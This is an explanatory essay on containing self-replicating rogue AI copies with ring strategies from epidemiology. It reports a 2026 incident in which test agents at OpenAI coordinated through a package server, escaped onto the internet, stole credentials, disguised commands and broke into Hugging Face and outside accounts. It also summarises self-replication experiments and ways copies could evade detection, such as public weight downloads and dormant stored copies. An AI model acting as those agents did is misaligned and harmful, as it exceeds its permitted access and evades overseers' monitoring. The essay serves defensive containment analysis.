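The attack began when agents taking a test of hacking skill inside OpenAI's research environment turned Artifactory, their shared internal server for software packages, into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board and about 700 of those joined the attack.

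If investigators had stopped every agent in the test because all of them shared one package server, the ring would have contained at least 20,000 agents, and its precision, the share who were attackers, would have been at most 3.5%. If they had stopped only the agents on the message board, precision would have been about 58%. This second ring looks as if it would have caught every attacker, but that is partly because the investigators used the board to find the attackers. Wijk and colleagues say that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant communication.

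In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents also disguised some of the commands they ran. All of the disguises they saw were small in scale. Livestock disease has no real counterpart to this problem, because a farmer may hide an infected animal but the virus cannot alter the farm's records.

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers that process datasets. They obtained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of servers managed as a single system, and a foothold in another. They also reached the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. According to noze, the data the agents obtained included five datasets with solutions to hacking tests.

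Agents also gained access to accounts at companies that had no part in the test. They used someone's account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to hold stolen credentials and other files. They took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a relay, though Modal's own platform remained secure. In an update to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services. Agents used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also passed data through public paste sites and screenshot services without breaking into them.

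The table judges, with hindsight, how each definition of neighbour would have fared.

| Link | What it would have covered | What it would have missed or hit needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Network reach | OpenAI's package server and research cluster | Every public server, once agents were on the internet |
| Shared credentials | Hugging Face's clusters, cloud accounts, code and messaging; the Organization 1 account | The Modal application, which required no login |
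| Shared software | The 41 dataset servers | Systems that agents entered with stolen keys |
| Payment or identity | Very little, since agents used other people's accounts | Almost everything |
| Nearby addresses | Probably some servers within each cluster | The jumps between companies |
| Same provider | Most affected systems within Hugging Face | The jumps between companies; at Modal, it would have hit every other customer |

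Shared credentials are the best criterion for identifying neighbours, and shared software identifies important ones that credentials miss. Neither covers the Modal application, which investigators could have found by following the channels that agents used to exchange data. For instance, the compromised servers at Hugging Face collected their instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. Any server or account that read from or wrote to that dataset during the attack warranted investigation, and Hugging Face could have identified them.

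No single company held all the records. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already reset two of those credentials, and its investigation had found both that account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Either company could have drawn a ring within its own systems and missed the part of the incident that took place in the other's.

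### What the two companies closed

OpenAI's first clean-up came before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the package server, OpenAI staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The staff took that installation offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, over two days, blocked the known weak points. Tests of hacking skill resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to use the package server as a message board and had reached the internet.

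That first ring contained little more than one server and its associated credentials. It left out the agents' model, which OpenAI had trained while an earlier message board was in use. It also left behind a signing key and other files from the earlier activity in the package server's storage. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found these files and used them to regain administrator access. The two groups never had to be active at the same time. A ring based only on live connections would miss this kind of link, and a shutdown that left the files in place would not remove it.

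The response on 20 July was much broader. OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, including its database and storage. They stopped the hacking test everywhere and later removed the package server from that research environment. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped training and running the main model involved and models derived from it. So it treated models with a common origin as neighbours even where no network link connected them, which makes sense if the danger lies partly in what a model has learned.

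Hugging Face used wider rings for some treatments than for others. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised all its users to replace their access tokens. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. Replacing a token takes fairly little effort, so it can make sense for everyone to do it, much as the simulations of Kleczkowski and colleagues favoured treating the whole population when treatment cost very little.

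Hugging Face also rebuilt servers on a large scale, though this takes more work. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the same post-mortem, says that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The team had trouble telling malicious code from harmless test code that the agents had scattered around, so it rebuilt any system it had doubts about. This is close to a preemptive cull, and it is unclear how many of the rebuilt systems had been compromised. Hugging Face owned these servers and could decide how much disruption to accept, but when a neighbour belongs to someone else, its owner may object.

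### Hubs and long-range links

Anyone who draws a ring one step out is assuming that the copy has moved only one step by then. That assumption is especially risky when a few hosts have far more links than the rest.

Suppose a network has 100 servers in ten groups of ten. Each server can reach the other nine in its group, and an extra server that installs updates, the *hub*, can exchange data with all 100. Investigators find a copy on an ordinary server and draw a ring one step out, which contains the other nine servers in its group and the hub. If the copy has already passed through the hub, about nine in ten of the servers it could have reached next are outside the ring. Drawing the ring two steps out doesn't help much, because it then contains every server in the network.

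Copies are also likely to reach a hub early. The hub in this example is one of 101 hosts but has 100 of the 1,100 link ends, or about 9%. A copy that followed links at random would therefore tend to land on it about nine times as often as one that picked hosts at random. A copy that looked for powerful credentials would probably get there sooner.

Hugging Face had a hub of this kind. noze reports that a single stolen credential gave full administrator rights on several internal clusters, because someone had mistakenly given a shared account too much access. OpenAI says the access was read-only at first and limited to one cluster, and that agents created a foothold in a second by other means. In either case, a ring around the first compromised server would have been too small unless it included everything that credential opened.

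One remedy is to secure the hubs before tracing the other neighbours. In the example, cancelling the update server's access cuts 100 links at once and leaves ten groups that cannot infect each other. Investigators can then check the hub's login records to see which groups a copy may already have reached. But an update server may routinely log in to all 100 machines every night, in which case the records would rule out very little.

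Links between organisations cause the same problem on a larger scale. An exposed password can connect two companies that have never done business together. In Kleczkowski and colleagues' simulations, a few long-range links like this could make a ring not worth its cost.

The jump to Hugging Face was even harder to foresee, because it started with a guess. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face says the agent had inferred that the company might host material for the test it was taking. Firewall rules and login records do not contain that sort of link. But in May, agents in unrelated training runs had used exposed Hugging Face credentials, once to look for a file that their task required. OpenAI has found no evidence that their most extensive use of such credentials that month was connected with the July attack, but anyone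 who had read the logs from those runs could have put Hugging Face on a list of likely neighbours two months before the attack.

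## Whether a ring can close before the copies move on

A list of neighbours goes out of date quickly if copies are still spreading. By the time investigators have found a rogue copy, traced its links and persuaded the owners of nearby servers to act, newer copies may be running on hosts that aren't on the list. The number of these newer copies depends mostly on three lengths of time.

### The arithmetic of the race

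Suppose that one copy arrives on a host and that the number of copies then doubles at a steady pace. Someone discovers the outbreak after the detection delay, and responders need some further time to close the ring. At that moment

copies at closure = 2^((detection delay + response time) / doubling time).

In an invented example, the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, starting from one, and detection takes 48 hours, so there are already 16 copies at discovery. If responders take another 24 hours to close the ring, they face 64 copies. If they take one hour, they face about 17.

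That is a large improvement, but even an instant response would leave 16 copies. Discovering the outbreak after 12 hours instead of 48 would leave only 8, even if responders still took a full day. Saving an hour has the same effect at either stage, but detection takes up two thirds of the total time here, so speeding it up can help more. Speeding up the response would help more if a provider took a week to answer an abuse report. Britain's 24/48-hour rule of 2001 could only shorten the response, because its deadlines ran from when someone reported the disease.

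Late discovery probably also slows the response, an effect the formula leaves out, because sixteen copies have sixteen sets of links to trace.

The formula assumes that the ring catches every copy. If responders remove 90% of 64 copies, about six remain, and at the same doubling time they grow back to 64 within about 40 hours.

### What computer worms showed

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) examined whether containment could outpace a computer worm like Code Red, which spread in 2001. It simulated a worm with 360,000 vulnerable hosts among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected host tried ten random addresses a second.

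"Internet Quarantine" compares two defences against a computer worm. *Address blacklisting* blocks all traffic from hosts known to be infected, so defenders have to find every infected host separately. *Content filtering* recognises the worm's code and blocks it wherever it comes from, so finding one infection is enough to protect everyone. A defence succeeded if it kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable hosts for 24 hours in at least 95% of simulated outbreaks. Blacklisting succeeded only if it took effect within 20 minutes of each infection, while filtering had to start within about two hours of the beginning of the outbreak. If blacklisting took two hours or more, the worm infected every vulnerable host within a day.

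A *branching process*, a model in which each infection causes a random number of new ones, explains the 20-minute figure. About one address in 11,900 belonged to a vulnerable host, so an infected host needed about 11,900 attempts on average to infect another. At ten attempts a second, that took 20 minutes. If defenders block each infected host sooner than that, R falls below 1.

In the AI example, copies double every 12 hours, so each copy produces another about every 17 hours on average. Investigators would therefore have to find and remove each copy within 17 hours of its arrival. That is about 50 times as long as defenders had against Code Red, but much less than the 48-hour detection delay in the example.

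Branching processes also show why the first few copies matter. Even when R is above 1, an outbreak can die out by luck. If R is 1.5 and infections happen independently at random, an outbreak that starts from one infection dies out about 42% of the time. With four separate initial infections, that chance falls to 3%.

Limiting how many new addresses a host may contact can help even if nobody has detected the worm. If each host could contact 10,000 new addresses before someone inspected it, R for the simulated worm would be about 0.84. A limit on contacts per second is weaker. Moore and colleagues note that it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but the growth would still be exponential. Either kind of limit would do less against a rogue copy that picks its targets carefully and needs few attempts.

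Defences also failed when too few networks took part. With a two-hour reaction time, content filtering at the edge of 75% of customer networks still let the worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable hosts. When the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic instead, infections stayed below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers. But a worm that tried 100 addresses a second reached 18% of hosts even when the top 100 providers filtered traffic almost instantly. Those providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm spread along the rest.

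A ring around rogue copies is closer to blacklisting than to content filtering, because responders have to find each copy or guess where it is. Content filtering needs a recognisable signature, and Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm looks different on every host, filtering is no better than blacklisting. Internet providers also can't read encrypted transfers, although they can see how much data is moving. So the stricter requirement, a deadline for every copy, probably applies to AI.

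### Palisade's replication experiments

Whether a ring can close in time depends on how fast the copies multiply, and three groups published experiments on this in 2026. In Palisade Research's experiment, an AI agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the new copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

Open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The table shows how far several models got, excluding runs in which they refused the task.

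| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

The Claude models almost always broke in. Over the nine months from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, they improved mostly at copying the weights and getting them to run, and newer models would probably do better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs.

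Refusals were common but were not a reliable safeguard. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and it succeeded in 19% of the remaining runs, or 7% of all runs. But the researchers could get around refusals by describing the task differently, and someone who has the weights can remove a model's safety training.

The experiments also tested whether a copy can make further copies. When the researchers used a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B to attack a new server, it succeeded in 9% of runs, then 6% at the next step. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human intervention after the first prompt. The researchers stopped the experiment after the third new copy. This was a single chain, so it shows that such spread is possible but not how often it would succeed.

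Palisade Research says each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt took an hour and succeeded, the number of copies would double hourly. If each copy made one attempt an hour and only 6% succeeded, the number would double about every 12 hours, as in the invented example. Both calculations assume that the copies never run out of targets, which is unrealistic.

The targets were also easy. Each had one planted weakness, held the login details the agent needed, and lacked defences such as intrusion detection. The prompt told the agent which server to attack. In Futurism, Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who doubted that anyone had done this in the wild, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

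### An adaptive worm on a larger network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm on an isolated network of 33 hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and household-type devices. The worm used a language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most AI models need to run at a useful speed. Hosts with a suitable GPU ran the model, and the others sent their requests to those hosts.

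The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. The longest chain reached seven generations. The paper also gives the exploited share of the network as 73.8%, but 23.1 of 33 hosts is 70%. The higher figure seems to be the share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified that it then exploited.

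Going from one infected host to about 21 in a week means doubling every 38 hours on average. The worm probably spread faster at first and slowed as it ran out of hosts, so the doubling time may have been shorter than 38 hours in the early phase, when a ring would be most useful.

As in the Palisade study, the researchers planted the weaknesses, though they chose ones common in real company networks. They also left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, so the experiments give little evidence of how long a worm with those features would go unnoticed.

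The worm read security advisories while it ran and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. A rogue copy could therefore find weaknesses to attack in the same advisories administrators use for patching, which is particularly bad for defenders who rely on patches.

### Anthropic's study of small devices

Zhou and Freeman's study for Anthropic, published in October, separately tested setting up a model and spreading to new hosts, and the results were very different.

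Small models could set up inference on new hosts. Qwen3.5-9B got it running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. On cheap TV boxes, though, setup would be extremely slow. A 26-billion-parameter model running across fifteen boxes produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. From such measurements, Anthropic estimated that setting up inference on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours with the larger one.

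Spreading was harder. The test network had eight simulated Android devices, and the researchers had deliberately left a way into each one open. GLM-5.2, working from its separate server, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that Zhou and Freeman treat these results as an upper bound because of the open entry point, and quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Only models too big for the devices could spread by themselves.

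The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's forecast that small models could replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. The forecast is rough because it extrapolates from a general index of AI capability. Even if such systems emerge, Anthropic expects them to spread slowly, and Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that they could take days to double in number.

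### What these speeds would mean for a ring

The table applies the race formula to speeds derived from the three studies. The three-day column uses the detection delay and slower response from the invented example. The last column uses a ten-day detection delay, which Palisade Research cites as the median for companies, plus one day to respond.

| Doubling time | Basis | Copies after 3 days | Copies after 11 days |
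|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Palisade Research: one attempt an hour, 6% successful | 64 | 4.2 million |
| 28 hours | Anthropic's shortest set-up time on TV boxes | 6 | About 690 |
| 38 hours | Guan and colleagues: average over a week | 4 | About 120 |
| 150 hours | Anthropic's longest set-up time on TV boxes | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |

None of these figures is a forecast. The Anthropic rows are calculated as if a small model could complete the whole sequence, each copy worked on one new host at a time, and no copy ever failed. The 4.2 million copies in the top row would need millions of poorly protected servers with powerful GPUs, so a real outbreak would run out of hosts long before reaching that number.

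Still, the table suggests that a ring could plausibly contain the slowest copies but has no realistic chance against the fastest unless detection improves greatly. If copies double every 150 hours, investigators could take ten days to notice and still face only a handful. If they double every 12 hours, investigators would need to notice within a day or two.

Ten days may also be the wrong delay to use. Companies usually notice an intrusion because of what the intruder does, so a copy that did little besides spread slowly might go undetected for longer. But transferring a large model might set off an alarm within minutes in a well-monitored data centre.

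### Large files, scarce hardware and visible traffic

AI copies are much bigger than conventional malware. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiments is about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, a common speed in data centres, but 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

Small models remove most of that delay. In his own test, Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls his lights. The file was only 768 megabytes, which the same home connection could send in about five minutes. But when Saxton gave the model a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests about anything else, it still produced a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. He wanted to try a version four times as large, but it needed more memory than the computer could spare. A model that makes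 such basic mistakes seems unlikely to manage a long intrusion.

Suitable hardware is scarce too. The larger Qwen model needed two H100s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs, and the 27-billion-parameter one needed a single A100, an older type. Palisade Research thinks the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding reachable GPU servers that are easy to break into. This obstacle is shrinking, since the two smaller models that succeeded should already fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

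The worm built by Guan and colleagues also needed a GPU on only some of its hosts. That design lets a worm spread to weaker devices, but if responders shut down the GPU hosts, the devices that depend on them can't plan attacks until they find another one. So a ring might do best to cover GPU hosts first, even ones slightly further from the index case. The researchers warn that a worm with several GPU hosts can't be stopped at a single point, so this strategy would work only while the worm had few GPU hosts.

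Cheap devices add little computing power. Anthropic considered a network of two million TV boxes, about the size of the largest recent botnet of this kind. Tom's Hardware reports that together they would provide about as much inference as 40 H100s. A ring that missed some TV boxes would therefore leave a persistent nuisance, but probably not a copy with much computing power.

Network traffic may be the best way to detect a copy early. Palisade Research lists large transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference software and network scanning as signs of replication. A model split across several devices creates even more traffic because its pieces constantly exchange data. But these signs are ambiguous in companies that work with AI, where staff move large models every day. The agents also used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so a rule based on one incident could miss the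 next.

In a minority of successful runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent avoided sending the weights between hosts. It noticed that the Qwen model was publicly available and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the model from Hugging Face. To a network administrator, this would look like an ordinary download, and the logs would contain no large transfer between the old copy's host and the new one. Hugging Face would have a record of the download, but perhaps among thousands of legitimate ones.

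A copy could also spread faster by using its model less. Tom's Hardware describes a possible hybrid in which conventional code does the routine work and the model takes over only when something unexpected happens. On easy targets, such a hybrid could spread nearly as fast as an ordinary worm. None of the three studies tested such a hybrid, so a well-designed attack may have shorter doubling times than those in the table.

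### Copies that are not running

A rogue copy can also sit on a disk without running. This is the closest counterpart to an infection without symptoms, because the host works normally and investigators have no reason to suspect it.

A stored copy is only partly like a patient without symptoms. The patient can infect others, which is why Fraser and colleagues' criterion depends on how much transmission happens before symptoms appear. A stored copy infects nothing until a person, a scheduled task or another copy starts it, so the danger is that the outbreak seems to be over and then begins again.

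The Palisade experiments provide some evidence that this can happen. After a successful replication, the researchers saved the new host's complete state and later loaded it on another machine. In some runs, the restarted copy broke into a new server and replicated again. Because people restarted the copy, this doesn't show that a stored copy would start by itself. But a company could accidentally do much the same by restoring a server from a backup made while a copy was on it.

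Failed attempts can also leave weights behind. In the runs in the Palisade table, agents copied the weights to 111 servers but got only 62 copies working, which left 49 servers with weights but no working copy. Those weights may have been incomplete or badly configured, but a more capable model that reached one of those servers later might get them running without another large transfer.

A ring drawn around running copies can easily miss hosts that store a copy without running it. Suppose a copy on server A leaves its files on server B in March, and A's owner wipes A in April for unrelated reasons. In June, investigators find a descendant of that copy running on server C. They trace C's passwords and connections, but B was linked only to A, and the connection logs from March have expired. The investigators could remove every running copy and still leave the one on B.

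Widening the ring helps only if it happens to include B and someone then searches B's disk. Traffic monitoring won't find B, because a stored copy sends no traffic, and temporarily isolating B would leave the files in place.

In a disk search, a multi-gigabyte model would stand out on a TV box but not on an AI company's servers. If the model is public, innocent users have the same file, so finding it proves little. The harness and prompt next to it would be more revealing, but they may be only a few kilobytes of text that differ from one host to the next.

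Even a few missed copies matter if responders can't tell when the danger has passed. Suppose a ring removes every running copy but leaves 20 stored ones, each with a 2% chance per week of being started. The chance that at least one starts within ten weeks is 98%. If a search finds and deletes half of them, the chance is still 87%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a partial search may only delay the next outbreak.

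The vaccination teams in Guinea could stop visiting a ring after 84 days because Ebola rarely takes more than three weeks to cause symptoms. A stored AI copy could still run years later if someone turned on the machine. But it would be the same old model, and by then administrators might have fixed the weaknesses it could once exploit.

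## Hardening the neighbours

A hardened neighbour keeps working, so responders can start hardening it before they know whether a copy has reached it. The owner of a host can take most of these measures alone, and a provider can apply some of them to all its customers at once.

### From closer monitoring to brief isolation

Closer monitoring is the least disruptive measure. It shortens the detection delay if a copy arrives, but it does not close any route. An owner can often switch on extra logging within an hour, and nothing stops working. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, is testing a tool that logs all outgoing traffic from its customers' automated build jobs, so that a connection to an unfamiliar address stands out. The main drawback is the time staff spend on false alarms.

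Patching closes a known weakness to every attacker. Installing a patch usually takes minutes or hours and may require restarting the service, but many organisations delay much longer. Guan and colleagues note that a patch for the weakness behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms of 2017, had been available for months when the worms struck. Updating quickly is also risky, because an update can carry malware. GitHub's update tool therefore now waits until an ordinary release is three days old before proposing it, but it proposes security fixes immediately.

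Replacing passwords and keys makes stolen ones useless. Cancelling a key can take seconds, but every program that uses it then fails until someone installs a new one, which may be why owners hesitate. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that a contractor exposed keys to the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a public collection of files named "Private CISA", after the US cybersecurity agency. The collection went offline shortly after the agency heard about it, but the keys stayed valid for another 48 hours.

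Defenders can also easily miss a key. The software company Grafana Labs noticed malicious activity on 11 May 2026, after an attack that spread through shared software, and replaced many of its access tokens. According to VPN Central's *Grafana GitHub Breach Tied to TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, the company missed one in a process that staff had judged unaffected, and the attackers used that token to get into its code. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attackers got no further than the company's GitHub environment.

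Responders should install new keys only on clean machines, because a copy that is still on the host can read the new key as easily as the old one. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a worm with a routine for deleting the user's files if it lost access to the services it was using to spread. The routine was switched off by default, but responders should still back up a host's data before cancelling its keys or cutting its connection.

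Limits on outgoing traffic and spending make it harder for a copy to leave a host it has already entered. An owner can apply a traffic rule in minutes, though working out which connections the business needs may take days. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) describes an earlier proposal to limit how quickly a computer can connect to others it hasn't contacted before. Most healthy computers rarely make such connections, so the limit slows a scanning worm, which makes them constantly, without affecting most users.

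A spending limit can stop a copy from renting more servers on a stolen account, but it can also stop the owner's own service on a busy day. Few owners of leaked keys seem to have set even a budget alert. In Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 2,754 leaked keys gave access to an account's budget settings, and only 262 of those accounts had an alert.

Brief isolation closes every network route to and from a host, and everything that depends on the network stops until someone inspects and releases the host. A network switch or the provider's firewall should enforce the isolation from outside the host. *Analyzing the Impact of Mitigation Strategies on the Spread of a Virus* (Nguyen, Bonnet and Défago, 2014) assumes that an infected computer ignores any message telling it to deactivate, which seems right for a rogue copy that controls its host.

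Platforms can also partly isolate accounts. Since June 2026, GitHub has made accounts that control widely used packages read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This prevents a thief from publishing during that time and gives the owner three days to notice, though the owner can't publish either.

### Isolating hosts on suspicion

Inspecting every suspicious host takes time, and many turn out to be healthy. Zou and colleagues propose isolating hosts so briefly that a false alarm hardly matters. Their *dynamic quarantine* blocks a host's traffic as soon as a detector flags suspicious behaviour, then releases the host after a fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. If the host is infected, the detector will probably catch it again soon.

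Suppose that the detector takes an average time D to raise an alarm about a host, and that each quarantine lasts for a time T. The host then spends this share of its time blocked:

T / (D + T).

In the paper's example, the detector catches an infected host after 5 seconds on average and each block lasts 10 seconds (T), so infected hosts are blocked two thirds of the time. The worm spreads at about a third of its normal speed. A healthy host sets off two false alarms a day, so it is blocked for about 20 seconds a day.

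Because the quarantine is short, the detector can be made much more sensitive without keeping healthy hosts offline for long. If a new setting caught infected hosts in 2.5 seconds but caused ten times as many false alarms, the worm's speed would fall to a fifth of normal, and each healthy host would be offline for a little over three minutes a day. If a healthy host instead had to wait four hours for an inspector after each false alarm, it would be offline a quarter of the time even at the original false alarm rate.

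GitHub takes a more cautious approach to npm, the registry it runs for shared JavaScript packages. It scans every new package, but a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts. GitHub says programmers publish more than 30,000 packages a day, so even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. A short automatic hold would presumably disrupt those programmers less than a removal.

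A worm under dynamic quarantine still reaches every vulnerable host eventually, unless someone also removes infections. Zou and colleagues therefore also simulated an outbreak in which staff cleaned about 1% of infected hosts every second. Their settings imply an R of about 7 without quarantine and 2.5 with it, so the worm still spread, but more slowly. With the same quarantine and cleaning, a worm whose R was below about 2.8 without quarantine would have died out.

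The simulated worm resembled Slammer, which in 2003 infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The formula matched the simulations well, except at the start, when too few hosts were infected for averages to be reliable. That is a drawback for a ring, which has to work while there are still few copies. The model also assumes that every host is equally likely to contact any other, so no host has neighbours. Responders could adapt it by making the detector more sensitive on hosts linked to a detected copy, but Zou and colleagues didn't test this.

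Dynamic quarantine would probably work less well against AI copies, because they may do little that a detector would notice. If the detector took two days to flag a compromised host, each quarantine would have to last four days to keep that host blocked two thirds of the time. A healthy host with one false alarm a month would then be offline about 12% of the time. But four days is long enough for a person to inspect the host. Automatic release therefore makes sense against a worm that spreads in seconds, while release after inspection seems better against copies that take hours or days to spread.

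### The response to the npm worm

GitHub, which runs the npm package registry, has hardened far more npm accounts than the ones it knew attackers had compromised. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through the registry. When a programmer installed an infected package, a script stole the keys on the programmer's computer, and the worm used them to publish infected versions of other packages. A rogue AI copy might also spread through stolen keys, though Shai-Hulud wasn't an AI system.

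GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) states that GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September. The company removed more than 500 compromised packages and, as heise online's *After major npm attack* reports, blocked uploads of new infected ones.

GitHub then hardened accounts that showed no sign of infection. Its *npm security update* (2025), published on 5 November, limited the life of keys that can publish packages to 90 days and gave programmers two weeks to stop using "classic tokens", an older kind of key. On 9 December, 86 days after learning of the worm, GitHub announced in *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) that it had cancelled all classic tokens. An ordinary login now expires after two hours.

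The new rules required a second login check for publishing, but left an option to skip it so that automated systems could still publish. On 19 May 2026, attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. The same day, npm cancelled every key that could publish without the second check, whether or not anyone had stolen it. SANS Internet Storm Center puts the number of cancelled keys at roughly 61,274. VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports that some automated publishing failed until programmers replaced their keys.

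Advance notice of a cancellation gives programmers time to prepare but leaves stolen credentials usable for longer. Before the 2025 cancellation, programmers had about five weeks, but any stolen classic token that its owner hadn't already cancelled could keep working until December. In the 2026 one, the stolen keys stopped working within a day, but so did many legitimate systems. Five weeks' notice would be too long if a rogue copy were doubling every 12 hours.

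GitHub has since closed more routes. Package owners can now require a person to approve each release, and a new version of npm's software stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows it. On 31 July, GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced that keys exempt from the second check could no longer create other keys or add people to a package, so such keys were evidently still in use two months after the mass cancellation.

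The attacks continued anyway. In August, a variant called ChainDrop compromised 444 packages after attackers took over one programmer's GitHub account, according to IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud*. In September, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that four releases containing an already documented version of the worm had got past npm's malware scanning.

These later attacks show that hardening hasn't kept such worms out of npm, but it may still have made the outbreaks smaller. The group behind the worm published the worm's source code in May 2026, which made it easier for others to launch attacks, and some of GitHub's new protections are optional. As with the British cull, nobody can observe how large the outbreaks would have been without the measures.

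### Automatic limits on leaked cloud keys

When AWS's systems find a customer's key in a public place, they automatically restrict the account user that owns it, without waiting for proof that a thief has used the key. AWS notifies the customer immediately afterwards. It describes its response as swift but doesn't say how long it takes. The key remains valid because cancelling it could break the customer's systems.

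The list of restrictions, which AWS last edited in March 2026, stops the user from starting new servers, creating further users or keys, and running AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service. A rogue copy with a stolen key would probably try to do all of these. But the restrictions don't shut down existing servers, so a copy already on one could keep running.

AWS says that the restrictions don't affect existing resources, though they can affect programs that use the leaked key. For instance, they block reading files from Amazon's storage service, so a website that used the key to load its pictures could no longer show them. This is still much less disruptive than closing the account.

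It isn't complete protection either. The security company Sysdig pointed out in 2024 that the restrictions covered only a limited set of actions, even after AWS had just added more. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that the restrictions still allow actions an attacker could use to do serious damage.

Customers often don't disable their leaked keys. Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, retested 10,616 of them in August 2026, and 88% still worked. Among 7,590 active users whose keys had leaked, 929 were under AWS's restrictions. AWS had flagged 112 of these at least three years earlier, and their keys still worked. A provider therefore can't count on the owner to act after the first automatic step, though the figures don't show how often AWS's warnings succeed, because customers who deleted their keys aren't among the active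 users.

About one in six of the 64,024 leaked keys in Truffle Security's wider collection were root keys, which control an entire account. Truffle Security says nobody can restrict a root key's permissions, and AWS attaches its restrictions only to users, groups and roles. This measure therefore does not seem to work on the most dangerous leaked keys.

### How far a patch resembles a vaccine

Unlike a vaccine, a patch blocks every attacker from using one particular way into a system. Patches are therefore useful against ordinary criminals but less reliable against a rogue copy that can look for another way in.

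A second way into a neighbour lowers e, the efficacy of the treatment, in the tracing condition R × (1 − p × e × s). In the earlier example, with R = 3, p = 0.8 and s = 0.95, the outbreak slowly died out when e was 0.9. It would grow if e fell below about 0.88.

Suppose a patch protects 90% of neighbours against a copy that can use only one method. A second method gets the copy into 30% of the hosts the patch would otherwise protect, and a third gets it into 30% of those still protected. The table starts with ten copies.

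| Methods the copy can try | e | R | New copies in the fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.56 | 93 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 316 |

These numbers are invented and may overstate the patch's benefit. In this example, R stays at 3 without a ring, but a copy with more methods would probably spread faster among unprotected hosts too.

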